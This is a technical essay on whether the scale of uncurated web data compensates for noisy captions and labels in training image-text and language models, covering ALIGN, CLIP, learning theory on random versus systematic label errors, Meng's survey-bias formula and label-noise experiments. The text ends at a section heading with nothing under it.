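# Does scale make up for noise? The argument for training AI on uncurated web data

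## What the argument says and where it came from

AI models that work with pictures and language learn from examples, which developers collect from the web in enormous numbers. Google researchers gathered 1.8 billion pairs of images and text to train a model called ALIGN. One pair is a photograph with the caption "file london barge race 2 jpg", which is a file name. The words "london", "barge" and "race" may help a model learn what such a scene looks like, but the rest is clutter, and the caption omits how many barges there are and where they are in the picture.

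The argument is that a model can learn as much from a huge number of captions like this one as from a much smaller set that people have carefully cleaned. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced ALIGN in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, where they wrote that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise". Noise here means text that has little or nothing to do with its image, as Jia and Yang (2021) explained in *ALIGN*, a post on Google's research blog. Critics called the idea "scale beats noise" and disputed it. The dispute matters partly because cleaning data takes labour, and a developer who trusts in scale will spend money on crawling and computing instead. It also matters because any mistakes that do not average out end up in the model.

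### How a model learns from scraped captions

A web scrape is a copy of web pages that a program makes by following links and saving what it finds. Many developers start instead from Common Crawl, an archive that a San Francisco nonprofit has published since 2011. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), a critical audit of one image-text collection, puts the archive's April 2021 edition at 3.1 billion pages and roughly 320 terabytes. A developer can extract each image from pages like these together with its alt text, the description attached to the image in the page's code.

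Alt text is meant for people: browsers display it when an image fails to load, and screen readers read it aloud to blind and low-vision users. Birhane and colleagues cite one study that found it on only about half the images on reputable, busy websites, and another that found it in 0.1 percent of 9.2 million tweets. Alt text that does exist may be a file name or a string of words meant to attract search engines. Even good alt text can be a poor training caption, because it may give an image's purpose instead of describing what it shows. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, gives different advice for images with different purposes. For a magnifying glass that works as a search button, the right alt text is "search", which doesn't mention the magnifying glass.

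ALIGN and its contemporary CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learn from image-caption pairs by contrastive training. Two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each turn their input into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. At every step the model receives a batch of $n$ pairs (16,384 in ALIGN's case) and scores every image in the batch against every caption. Training then adjusts both networks so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the captions of the other images. For the image-to-text direction, the quantity that training pushes down is

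$$L_{\text{image-to-text}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}\right) - \frac{s_{ii}}{\tau}\right]$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the score of the $i$-th image against the $k$-th caption (the similarity of their two vectors), $s_{ii}$ is the image's score against its own caption, and $\tau$ is a number that controls how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. A second term does the same from text to image. After training, the model can sort pictures into categories it never had labels for: it compares a picture with "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the best match. Researchers call its success rate on such a task zero-shot accuracy.

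This formula counts whatever text came with the image as the right answer, even if the caption is wrong. If the barge photograph had come with the alt text "cristina", training would have pulled the picture towards "cristina", and only the captions of similar photographs could have pulled it back.

Developers therefore remove some of the worst pairs beforehand, so "uncurated" is a matter of degree. Curation means choosing, cleaning or balancing training data, and filtering is the part of it that discards examples. Jia and colleagues filtered ALIGN's data lightly. They dropped pornographic images, very small or very elongated ones, and any image that appeared with more than 1,000 different alt texts. They also dropped captions shared by more than ten images (such as "cristina"), captions with very rare words, and captions shorter than three words or longer than twenty. Other datasets are filtered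 much more heavily. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that LAION, a volunteer project that builds public image-text datasets, kept only about a tenth of what it crawled. For text, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts the share of Common Crawl that survives in DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered dataset, at around 1 percent.

One more piece of background is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it has seen. A common form is

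$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. The last two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, with diminishing returns: if $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times the data halves the data term. $E$ is the error that remains however large the model and dataset become. When the training data contain mistakes and the test does not, the effect of scale depends on which constant the mistakes change. If they only make $B$ larger, a developer can compensate with more data, but if they raise $E$, no amount of the same data will remove the added error. Much of the disagreement about scale and noise is about which of these happens, and for which tasks.

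### Precursors, 2001 to 2017

The belief that more data improves results is older than web-scale image datasets. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001), who wanted a better grammar checker at Microsoft, tried giving existing methods more text before inventing new ones. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so nobody had to label the examples by hand. They assembled a billion words, a thousand times more than the largest training set anyone had used for the problem, and trained four simple methods on increasing amounts of it. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of text and had not levelled off at a billion words.

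That experiment tested quantity alone, because the labels were correct. Banko and Brill also ran a version in which some labels were wrong. They trained ten classifiers on samples from one million correctly labelled words, used them to label the rest of the corpus, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2 percent with the original million words to 97.2 percent after the classifiers had processed about 100 million more, but fell to 95.9 percent at 500 million. Correct labels for the whole billion words gave 98.8 percent. When Banko and Brill accepted every machine-made label, not just the unanimous ones, accuracy at 500 million words was much lower. It was 76 percent for "then" and "than", and 53 percent for "among" and "between", where the original million words alone had given 82 percent. They attributed the decline to bias in how the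 extra examples were selected. Those examples reproduced the classifiers' own blind spots, and a larger corpus added more of them.

Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued outright for messy data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of one million English words, with a trillion-word corpus that Google had released in 2006. The Google corpus came from unfiltered web pages, was full of broken sentences and spelling mistakes, and lacked the Brown Corpus's hand-corrected grammatical labels. They judged that being a million times larger outweighed all this. A trillion words capture even rare turns of phrase, and they thought it almost always a mistake to throw rare events away, since so much of the web consists of things that are individually rare but collectively common. The article is an essay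 and contains no experiment comparing clean text with dirty text, and its argument is about coverage, not about whether errors cancel one another out.

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to images, using an internal Google dataset of 300 million images with 375 million labels. An algorithm had chosen the labels from more than a billion candidates, using signals from web pages and users' behaviour, but about 20 percent were still wrong. Nobody could tell how many correct labels were missing. The researchers trained a network on these images and then adapted it to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. On a standard measure of detection accuracy it scored 36.7, against 34.3 for the same network trained on ImageNet, a hand-labelled set of 1.2 million images. Performance rose with the logarithm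 of the number of images, and larger networks gained more from the full set. The researchers wrote that it seemed "the scale of data can overpower noise in the label space".

The experiment gives the argument some support, but it cannot show how much the wrong labels reduced performance, because the noisy set was about 250 times as large as the clean one and there was no clean set of 300 million images to compare it with. Sun and colleagues also mention that their labelling algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. This error is systematic. It comes from a word that the animal and the glasses share, so it will recur wherever a shop sells such frames, and a bigger scrape will contain more of these mistakes.

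### "Scale beats noise"

By 2021 the best-known image-text datasets were fairly small because their makers cleaned them. Google had heavily filtered Conceptual Captions, its dataset of about three million web images, and rewritten the alt text. Jia and colleagues collected data the same way but skipped most of the cleaning, which they described as trading quality for scale. Their model set records on several tests. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on a random sample of their noisy pairs outperformed one trained on Conceptual Captions once the sample was four times as large.

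In October of that year Birhane and colleagues published their audit of LAION-400M, a public dataset of some 414 million image-text pairs, in which they found pornography, slurs and stereotypes. They asked how the field had come to regard such a dataset as acceptable and put much of the blame on ALIGN, which they said had cemented a "simple yet powerful belief that 'scale beats noise'". As they saw it, researchers first call the widespread mismatch between images and alt text "noise", which makes it sound harmless. Then they offer scale as the cure, assuming that wrong captions will somehow be "averaged out" by correct ones elsewhere in the dataset. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit, repeats the phrase and complains that nobody had replicated ALIGN's comparison of size and quality.

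The averaging explanation is the critics' reconstruction and appears in neither Jia and colleagues' paper nor Jia and Yang's blog post. Their case rests on results, since they trained the model on noisy data and found that it did well. They also warned that harmful alt text could reinforce harms and that the data might need balancing to keep the model from picking up stereotypes. Still, the reconstruction is a natural one, because "noise" is a term from statistics, where noise does average out, and a reader who asks why scale should help will probably arrive at the same explanation. An objection to that explanation does not change ALIGN's scores, although the scores do not prove the explanation right.

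### Three claims under one name

It helps to separate what people may mean when they say that scale makes up for noise.

The most modest version is the *substitution reading*: enough noisy data can match a smaller clean set on a given test. Jia and colleagues claimed this, and it is fairly easy to check by training the same model on a clean set and on noisy sets of increasing size. If a noisy set matches the clean one, the ratio of their sizes shows how many noisy examples replace one clean example. If the noisy results level off below the clean one, the claim is false for that test. A ratio found with three million clean pairs may not hold for 300 million, and one found for recognising objects may not hold for counting them. Training on the extra examples also takes more computing time. Even if the large noisy set clearly produces the better model, cleaning that set might have produced a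 better one still.

The *averaging reading* is that scale makes up for noise because errors cancel out across many examples. This requires the errors to be random, meaning unrelated to what the image shows. Systematic errors depend on what the image shows or on who wrote the caption, so they go in the same direction each time and don't cancel out. To test this reading, researchers can add random errors to clean data and see whether more examples make up for them. They can also read web captions to see whether the real errors look random.

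Omissions are the hard case for this argument. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that someone who posts a picture from a sports ground is far more likely to write "at the game today!" than to report that 37 people are standing behind a field. This habit of leaving out what is obvious or beside the point is called reporting bias. They estimate that only about 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION's two-billion-pair dataset actually describe where things are in relation to one another. If nearly everyone leaves out the same information, few other captions can supply it.

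Averaging could be the wrong explanation even if substitution is right. A large scrape may work better because it contains more kinds of things, as Halevy and colleagues supposed. A large model may also learn to tell junk from ordinary text and keep the two apart, which is roughly what Mohri and colleagues suspect happens when they mix random strings of letters into training text.

The *no-filtering reading*, the boldest of all, holds that with enough data and computing power, curation is unnecessary or even harmful. ALIGN is not evidence for it, because Jia and colleagues did filter their data. Mohri and colleagues defend it for language models, writing that "the best data filter is no data filter", but only if the model is large enough, it trains for long enough (usually with many passes over the same text), and the comparison ignores how much computing is used. The right test is to train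 on a whole pool of web data and on filtered portions of the same pool, then compare the best result that each can reach. A filter that gave better results than the whole pool at every scale researchers could afford would count against the claim.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share of data to keep grows slowly with compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten times the compute multiplied the share by about 1.8 in one pool of web text and by about 1.4 in another. At $10^{23}$ operations, the predicted optimum was still only the top 30 percent of the first pool and the top 10 percent of the second. These results support loosening filters for larger training runs, but not removing them.

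Mohri and colleagues also concede that one could construct data that would do harm at any scale, such as false statements written in the style of reliable ones. They did not find much of this in Common Crawl. However, they mainly measured how well a model predicts three collections of comparatively clean text, and a model could do well on that measure and still have absorbed the kind of stereotypes that worried Birhane and colleagues.

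## Theory: which errors cancel as data grows and which do not

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a part that stays. Suppose that half of all dog photographs on the web show a dog indoors, and that a researcher tries to work this out from captions alone. Suppose also that owners mention the sofa more readily than the lawn, so that the captions point to 55 percent. If she reads $n$ captions, the average squared gap between her estimate and the truth (the mean squared error) is

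$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The bias, the difference between what the captions indicate and the truth, is 0.05. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer, $\sigma$, is about 0.5. With 100 captions, the random part of the error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, is also 0.05, and the typical total error is about 0.07. A billion more captions cut the random part to 0.000016 but leave the total at 0.05. The researcher could get the same typical error by looking at 100 randomly chosen photographs herself. More generally, a dataset with a bias of size $b$, however large, can't give a more accurate estimate than $(\sigma/b)^2$ clean examples.

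In the scaling law, random errors therefore enlarge the data term, while systematic errors raise the floor $E$. Training a model is more complicated than estimating one percentage, but learning theory has a similar division, and it also gives the number of extra examples needed to make up for random errors.

### Labels flipped at random

The classical result is from Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagine a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. For a while she searches every traveller and records who was smuggling. Each search independently gives the wrong verdict with probability $\eta$, for example because she overlooks a stash or because someone has hidden contraband in an innocent person's bag. She then chooses, from a finite list of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest records, since the errors may leave no rule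 that fits them all.

Take a rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with the records when the rule is wrong and the search was right, or when the rule is right and the search was wrong:

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the records. A rule that misjudges a share $d$ of cases has a disagreement rate that is higher by $d(1-2\eta)$, whereas with perfect records it would be higher by $d$. If 40 percent of verdicts are wrong, a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 42 percent of the records and the correct rule with 40 percent, so the gap is two percentage points instead of ten.

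The number of examples needed to detect a gap between two such percentages grows with the inverse square of the gap, so random flips multiply the data requirement by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ is 2.8 at $\eta = 0.2$ and 25 at $\eta = 0.4$. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) expresses the same result as an effective sample size, in which $D$ examples with random label flips carry as much information as $D(1-2\eta)^2$ clean ones. A billion labels of which 40 percent are wrong are therefore equivalent to 40 million correct ones. The paper's scaling law for language models follows the same logic, with a quality factor that affects only the data term and not the floor.

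The method breaks down at $\eta = 0.5$. As *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a chapter of Kearns and Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, points out, every label is then a fair coin toss and no amount of computation can recover the rule. Below that point, the official doesn't need to know how unreliable her searches are. Angluin and Laird show that she can estimate $\eta$ from the records, because the best rule's rate of disagreement with them approaches $\eta$. They also show that finding the best rule can be computationally intractable even for simple kinds of rules, so their general result is about how much information the examples contain, not how easily a computer can extract it.

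This supports the averaging reading well, as long as the errors are independent of the example. At the opposite extreme, theorists let an adversary choose the errors to do as much damage as possible. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises the contrast: when labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, many algorithms can still reach any accuracy, whereas in several adversarial models the final error essentially can't fall below the share of corrupted examples. More data can therefore make up for 40 percent random errors but may not make up for even 5 percent adversarial ones. Errors in alt text fall between these extremes, since most people who write it aren't trying to sabotage a model, but their mistakes aren't purely random.

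### Errors that depend on the example

Even without an adversary, errors can survive any amount of data if they are concentrated on some examples. Angluin and Laird give a case with two items that both belong to the category being learned. Item *a* makes up a tenth of the data and has the wrong label 60 percent of the time. Item *b* makes up the rest and has the wrong label 48 percent of the time. The correct rule, which accepts both items, disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels. A rule that accepts only *b* disagrees with 47.2 percent, so a learner that minimizes disagreement chooses the wrong rule even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

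The average error rate can be far lower than that. If *b*'s labels were always right, only 6 percent of the labels in the whole dataset would be wrong. Errors at this rate would raise the data requirement by less than a third if they were spread at random. But because they are all on *a*, the learner stays wrong about *a* and grows more certain as data is added. An audit that finds 94 percent of labels correct is therefore not enough to show whether more data can make up for the rest.

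With more than two labels, it helps to write down what the learner sees. Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the probability that $k$ is the correct label for image $x$, and let $T_{ky}(x)$ be the chance that someone writes $y$ when the correct label is $k$. The labels in the dataset then follow the distribution

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, T_{ky}(x)$$

The usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so a flexible enough model with enough examples converges to $\tilde p$ rather than $p$. Whether this matters depends on how people use the model.

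If users need only a classifier's top choice, the correct label has to remain the most common one for that image. This condition can be easy to meet. Suppose only 20 percent of the labels for some kind of image are right and the other 80 percent are spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets 0.8 percent, so the right one is still by far the most common. If 45 percent are right and the other 55 percent all name the same wrong thing, the classifier will choose the wrong answer. The result therefore depends on whether the errors concentrate on the same wrong label, which is likely when they have a common cause, as when a labelling algorithm at Google confused tortoise-shell glasses with tortoises.

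Label errors do more harm to a model that reproduces probabilities, because the model copies the errors even when the right answer is still the most likely one. If 10 percent of the labels on pictures of such glasses are "tortoise", a well-trained classifier will give "tortoise" a probability of 10 percent. A model that writes captions by sampling from its probabilities will write "tortoise" about one time in ten. Further training on the same kind of data only brings that figure closer to 10 percent.

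Language models work by probabilities like these. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They briefly checked how common such statements are in Common Crawl by taking exam questions on four subjects, finding documents with matching keywords, and asking a small OpenAI model to judge them. For the average astronomy question, about two of some 30 documents supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Most of the rest did neither. The right answer is therefore more common than wrong ones in astronomy, but a model that followed these proportions would still be wrong about one time in fifteen. The check covered only exam subjects, about which people have less reason to publish false claims than about, say, politics or medicine sold online.

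### Swapped captions in contrastive training

CLIP and ALIGN score images against whole captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. To understand how errors affect these models, we need to know what scores an ideal model would give.

Take an image $x$ and a batch of captions, one of which came with it while the others came with other images. Let $p(t \mid x)$ be the chance that image $x$ comes with caption $t$, and $p(t)$ the frequency of that caption in the whole collection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $t_j$ is the one that belongs to $x$ is

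$$\frac{r(x,t_j)}{\sum_k r(x,t_k)}, \qquad \text{where } r(x,t) = \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}$$

The contrastive loss is lowest when the model's scores reproduce these probabilities, which happens when $e^{s/\tau}$ is proportional to $r$ (with $s$ and $\tau$ as in the earlier loss formula). So the model learns $r$, which is how many times more often a caption occurs with this image than in general.

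Now replace the captions of a randomly chosen share $\eta$ of the images with captions drawn at random from the whole collection. The overall frequency of each caption stays the same, and the captions that come with $x$ become a mixture:

$$\tilde p(t \mid x) = (1-\eta)\,p(t \mid x) + \eta\,p(t)$$

Dividing by $p(t)$ gives the ratio that the model now learns:

$$\tilde r = (1-\eta)\,r + \eta$$

This is a straight line with a positive slope, so captions keep their ranking. With 40 percent of captions swapped, ratios of 100, 2 and 0.01 become 60.4, 1.6 and 0.41. A zero-shot classifier picks the category with the highest score, so it gives the same answers as before. The gaps between ratios shrink, most of all at the bottom, where no ratio can fall below $\eta$ and a caption that contradicts the picture looks only mildly unlikely.

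The ranking holds at any $\eta$ below 1, even if nine captions in ten are random, because the random captions are spread across everything that people write. Yes-or-no labels become useless when half of them are flipped, because every error gives the same wrong answer.

That derivation assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any ratio. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, work out how much swapped pairs harm learning when data is limited, using a simplified setting. Images and captions are each a linear function of a few hidden factors plus dense random noise, and the encoders are also linear. An image and its caption share the same hidden factors in a clean pair but have unrelated ones in a swapped pair. Training then amounts to finding the main directions in which images and captions vary together.

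Swapped pairs contribute nothing to this on average. They shrink the shared signal in proportion to the clean share $c = 1-\eta$ but leave its direction alone. The random fluctuations, meanwhile, still fall off as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the fluctuations by the signal gives an error of about

$$\frac{1}{c\sqrt{n}}$$

and Pareek and colleagues prove both that the error is no worse than this and that in some cases it is no better. Keeping the error constant therefore takes $1/c^2$ times as many pairs. If a filter could identify and discard every swapped pair, $cn$ clean ones would remain and the factor would be only $1/c$. The table compares these costs with the cost of random flips in Angluin and Laird's setting.

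| Share of examples with random errors | Flipped yes-or-no labels | Swapped captions, no filter | Swapped captions, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 times the data | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 49% | 2,500 times | 3.8 times | 2 times |

Pareek and colleagues study a more realistic, imperfect filter. They train a model on the noisy pairs, use it to score those pairs, and train again on the ones that score well. When the clean share is fairly large, the error is at most about $1/\sqrt{cn}$, which is the same scaling as with a perfect filter. So even when every error is random and scale makes up for noise, filtering can reach the same accuracy with less raw data. In this setting the theory supports the substitution reading but not the no-filtering reading.

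This all depends on the swaps being random. Pareek and colleagues consider that a reasonable model of the web, since automated scraping pairs many images with irrelevant text. It probably is reasonable for file names and stray advertising copy, although even a shop's file names are related to what it sells. It is much less reasonable for the two faults described in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025). Selection bias occurs when captions mention some properties of a scene and never others, and perturbation bias occurs when they mention a property but get it wrong.

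Both change $r$ itself. Suppose captions give an object's shape and colour but never its size. Pictures of a large red ball and a small red ball then get the same captions with the same frequencies, so $r$ is the same for both pictures whatever the caption, and the training data give the model no reason to score "a large red ball" differently for the two. More captions of this kind will only make the estimates of these equal values more precise.

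Wrong captions can do more harm in contrastive training than in ordinary classification, because $r$ divides by how common a caption is. Go back to the tortoise-shell glasses, and treat captions as single words for simplicity. Say that 90 percent of these pictures come with "glasses" and 10 percent with "tortoise". An ordinary classifier would choose "glasses". But if "glasses" makes up one caption in a hundred across the collection and "tortoise" one in a thousand, the ratios are

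$$r_{\text{glasses}} = \frac{0.9}{0.01} = 90, \qquad r_{\text{tortoise}} = \frac{0.1}{0.001} = 100$$

and an ideal contrastive model ranks "tortoise" first. The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A systematic error that uses a rare word can win even when most of the captions for that kind of image are right.

### Large samples that nobody drew at random

Captions can also mislead when every one of them is true, if the ones that reach the dataset are an unusual selection. Survey statisticians know this problem well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, asked how much a very large sample is worth when people have selected themselves into it, and derived an exact expression for its error:

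$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population in the sample and $\sigma$ is how much the answers vary across the population. The important quantity is $\rho$, the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. If supporters of a candidate are a little less willing to talk to pollsters, $\rho$ is slightly negative. The equation holds however the sample was collected, because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation.

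Setting this error equal to that of a proper random sample gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the polls of the final weeks together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large online survey he estimated $\rho$ at about $-0.005$ for people who voted for Donald Trump. The formula then gives

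$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 404$$

so 2.3 million answers are worth about as much as 400 from a random sample. The naive margin of error would be 0.06 percentage points, and the honest one is about 5 points.

Response rates help explain how a correlation of 0.005 can have this effect. If two candidates are exactly tied, and 0.95 percent of one candidate's supporters answer the poll while 1.05 percent of the other's do, the poll will show 47.5 percent against 52.5. An error of 2.5 points is typical of a random sample of 400, and it stays at 2.5 points if the pollsters reach ten times as many people with the same skew. In that case $f$ rises to 10 percent, $\rho$ rises to about 0.017, and the effective sample size is still 400. Reaching more people reduces the error only if it raises the underrepresented candidate's share of respondents.

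Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps $\rho$ at roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the population. Self-selection does not, and for a given $\rho$ the error grows with $\sqrt{N}$ relative to that of a random sample of equal size. Meng calls this the law of large populations, and sums up the danger as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Sampling a larger share of the population reduces the error only slowly. With $\rho$ at 0.05, answers from half of all eligible American voters, some 115 million people, would again be only as accurate as a random sample of 400. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post about surveys of Covid vaccination, adds that a sample of 99 percent of the population would be nearly free of error even if it were somewhat biased, and that people wrongly expect the same of samples that are merely big.

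The formula applies to web data with some restrictions. It describes averages over a population, such as the share of nurses who are men, and assumes that the recorded answers are true. A model that learns such proportions from the web is exposed to this kind of error. Reporting bias is one example, since whether people mention a fact depends on what the fact is. Recognising what is in a given picture is a different task. If the web has too many pictures of weddings and too few of factories, but the captions for both are correct, the link between picture and caption is still sound. The model only sees fewer factories, and more data can help with that.

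Mohri and colleagues make a similar distinction for text. They suspect that language models cope well with an unusual mix of documents but suffer when the data contain wrong continuations for a given context. In a small example from one of their experiments, they added twice as much text with shuffled word order as normal text. This improved the model's predictions over whole documents, but not for the first word, where the model has no context to help it tell whether the document is shuffled.

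### When a model does better without cleaning

Mohri and colleagues treat a model's answer to a question as a vote among similar training examples. Under this assumption, cleaning the data by removing examples improves the answer only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. If 70 percent of the relevant examples are right, a filter that keeps half of those and a quarter of the wrong ones raises the figure to 82 percent. A filter that keeps half of each leaves it at 70 percent and halves the data. An aggressive filter may also remove nearly all the right examples on some rare subject along with the wrong ones.

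Cleaning can also mean collecting several labels for each example and merging them into one, as the makers of hand-labelled datasets often do. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on the majority vote with training on every label separately. In its model, $m$ people assign every example to one of two categories. They all follow the same underlying rule, but each makes random mistakes, more often on examples near the boundary between the categories.

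Whether to keep every label or only the majority vote depends on whether the model can represent how the labels came about. If it can, keeping every label is better. The variance of the learned rule then falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of labellers per example, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for majority votes. With 100 labellers, that is roughly a hundredfold reduction instead of a tenfold one. The model's probabilities are also correct, whereas a model trained on majority votes becomes overconfident because a 51 to 49 split is recorded as a plain yes. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly artificial one, models trained on all the labels had lower error and more accurate probabilities than models trained on majority votes.

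The advantage reverses when the model cannot represent the labelling process, for instance because it treats labellers of differing reliability alike. Extra labels then stop reducing the variance of the method that keeps them all, while majority voting continues to improve at its slower rate. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) construct cases in which training on raw labels settles on the wrong classifier when the loss is even slightly mis-specified, while training on merged labels still finds the best one. Web images seldom come with several captions to merge, but a developer could pool the labels of similar images, which Cheng and Duchi's framework also allows.

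Pareek and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because their linear model cannot represent that some pairs are swapped, and it gains from filtering. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model, by contrast, keeps junk apart from ordinary text. They illustrate this with a small linear network that has to learn several tasks at once, each with its own kind of input. If the network has at least as much capacity as there are tasks, useless tasks do not harm its performance on useful ones. With less capacity, it has to give something up, which may be a useful task.

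That argument works only when noisy and clean examples have different inputs. A model can learn to treat random strings as a separate kind of document because they look different from ordinary text. But a picture of tortoise-shell glasses looks the same whether its caption is correct or says "tortoise", so extra capacity doesn't help the model tell the two cases apart.

Merging labels has the same weakness, because Cheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the same correct rule, with random errors. If 101 people label an image independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If the image is misleading and each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, and asking more people lowers that figure further.

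## Experiments that add errors on purpose

To measure how much harm errors do, researchers take data they trust, corrupt a known share of it, and train the same model on the clean and corrupted versions. Because they know which examples are wrong, they can separate the effect of errors from the other differences between a web scrape and a curated dataset. However, they measure only how well the model tolerates the errors they chose to add. The experiment can't show which errors the web contains, so its relevance to scraped captions depends on how closely the added errors resemble real ones.

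### Random labels that outnumber correct ones

The most striking results come from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more copies of them with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still recognised about 91 percent of test digits when there were 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was over 85 percent with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per correct one, the right category was among the network's five best guesses more than 70 percent of the time.

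Counting the labels makes the MNIST result less surprising. A random label is right one time in ten, so with 100 random labels for every correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels on pictures of a 4 are "4", and each of the other nine digits gets about 10. The correct label leads by only one percentage point, but it leads for every digit, and a network with enough examples can detect that.

The network needs many more examples as the proportion of random labels rises. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty, so the whole training set grew from about 22,000 examples to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues describe the growth in clean labels as slightly faster than linear in the ratio of noisy to clean labels. The theory of random errors predicts similar growth. If there are $r$ random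 labels per clean one, the correct label's lead is proportional to $1/(1+r)$, and the total number of examples needed to detect a lead grows with its inverse square, by the same reasoning that gives the factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ for flipped labels. The total should then grow as $(1+r)^2$ and the clean part of it as $1+r$. Going from ten to fifty random labels multiplies $1+r$ by 4.6, which is close to the roughly fivefold increase in clean labels in the experiment.

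Rolnick and colleagues also tested whether the errors cancel. Random labels pull a network in all directions, so within a large training batch their effects should mostly cancel while those of the correct labels add up. Larger batches did make training more robust. To simulate an infinitely large batch, the researchers replaced the noisy labels with a formula for their average effect, and accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. These results directly support the averaging explanation for random label errors.

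The design favours noise in one way, because the number of clean labels never fell. In most earlier experiments, each wrong label replaced a right one, so more noise also meant less correct data. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. They also note that clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

Errors in real datasets are rarely spread evenly over all the wrong answers, so a second test made some wrong digits more common than others. A parameter, $\delta$, sets how uneven the errors are. At $\delta = 0$ all wrong digits are equally common, and at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong digit is as frequent as the right one. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level at $\delta = 0$ until $\delta$ was nearly 1, which agrees with the condition from learning theory that the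 correct label only has to remain the most common. It made little difference whether the most common wrong digit looked like the right one.

In all these tests, however, the wrong label depended at most on the image's category, never on the individual image. A carelessly written 4 was no more likely to be labelled "9" than a neat one. Each image also appeared once with its correct label, so no type of image had mostly wrong labels. If people had labelled every careless 4 as "9", the network would have learned that careless 4s are 9s, even if every other label had been correct. The tortoise-shell glasses are an example of this.

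Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, trained CLIP-style models on YFCC15M, a set of captioned photographs, after randomly swapping between 5 and 30 percent of the captions. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each model's image encoder. When the classifier's training and test pictures came from the same source, swapping 5 or 10 percent of the captions slightly improved accuracy, and swapping more reduced it. When the test pictures were of a different kind, such as sketches instead of photographs, any swapping reduced accuracy.

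The theory of random swaps doesn't predict the small improvement. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the encoder spreading its representation of images over more dimensions, which helps the classifier up to a point. A developer who tests a model only on familiar pictures could wrongly conclude that a few mismatched captions are harmless. The amount of training data was the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many more pairs would have made up for the loss on unfamiliar pictures.

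### Do added errors change the scaling law?

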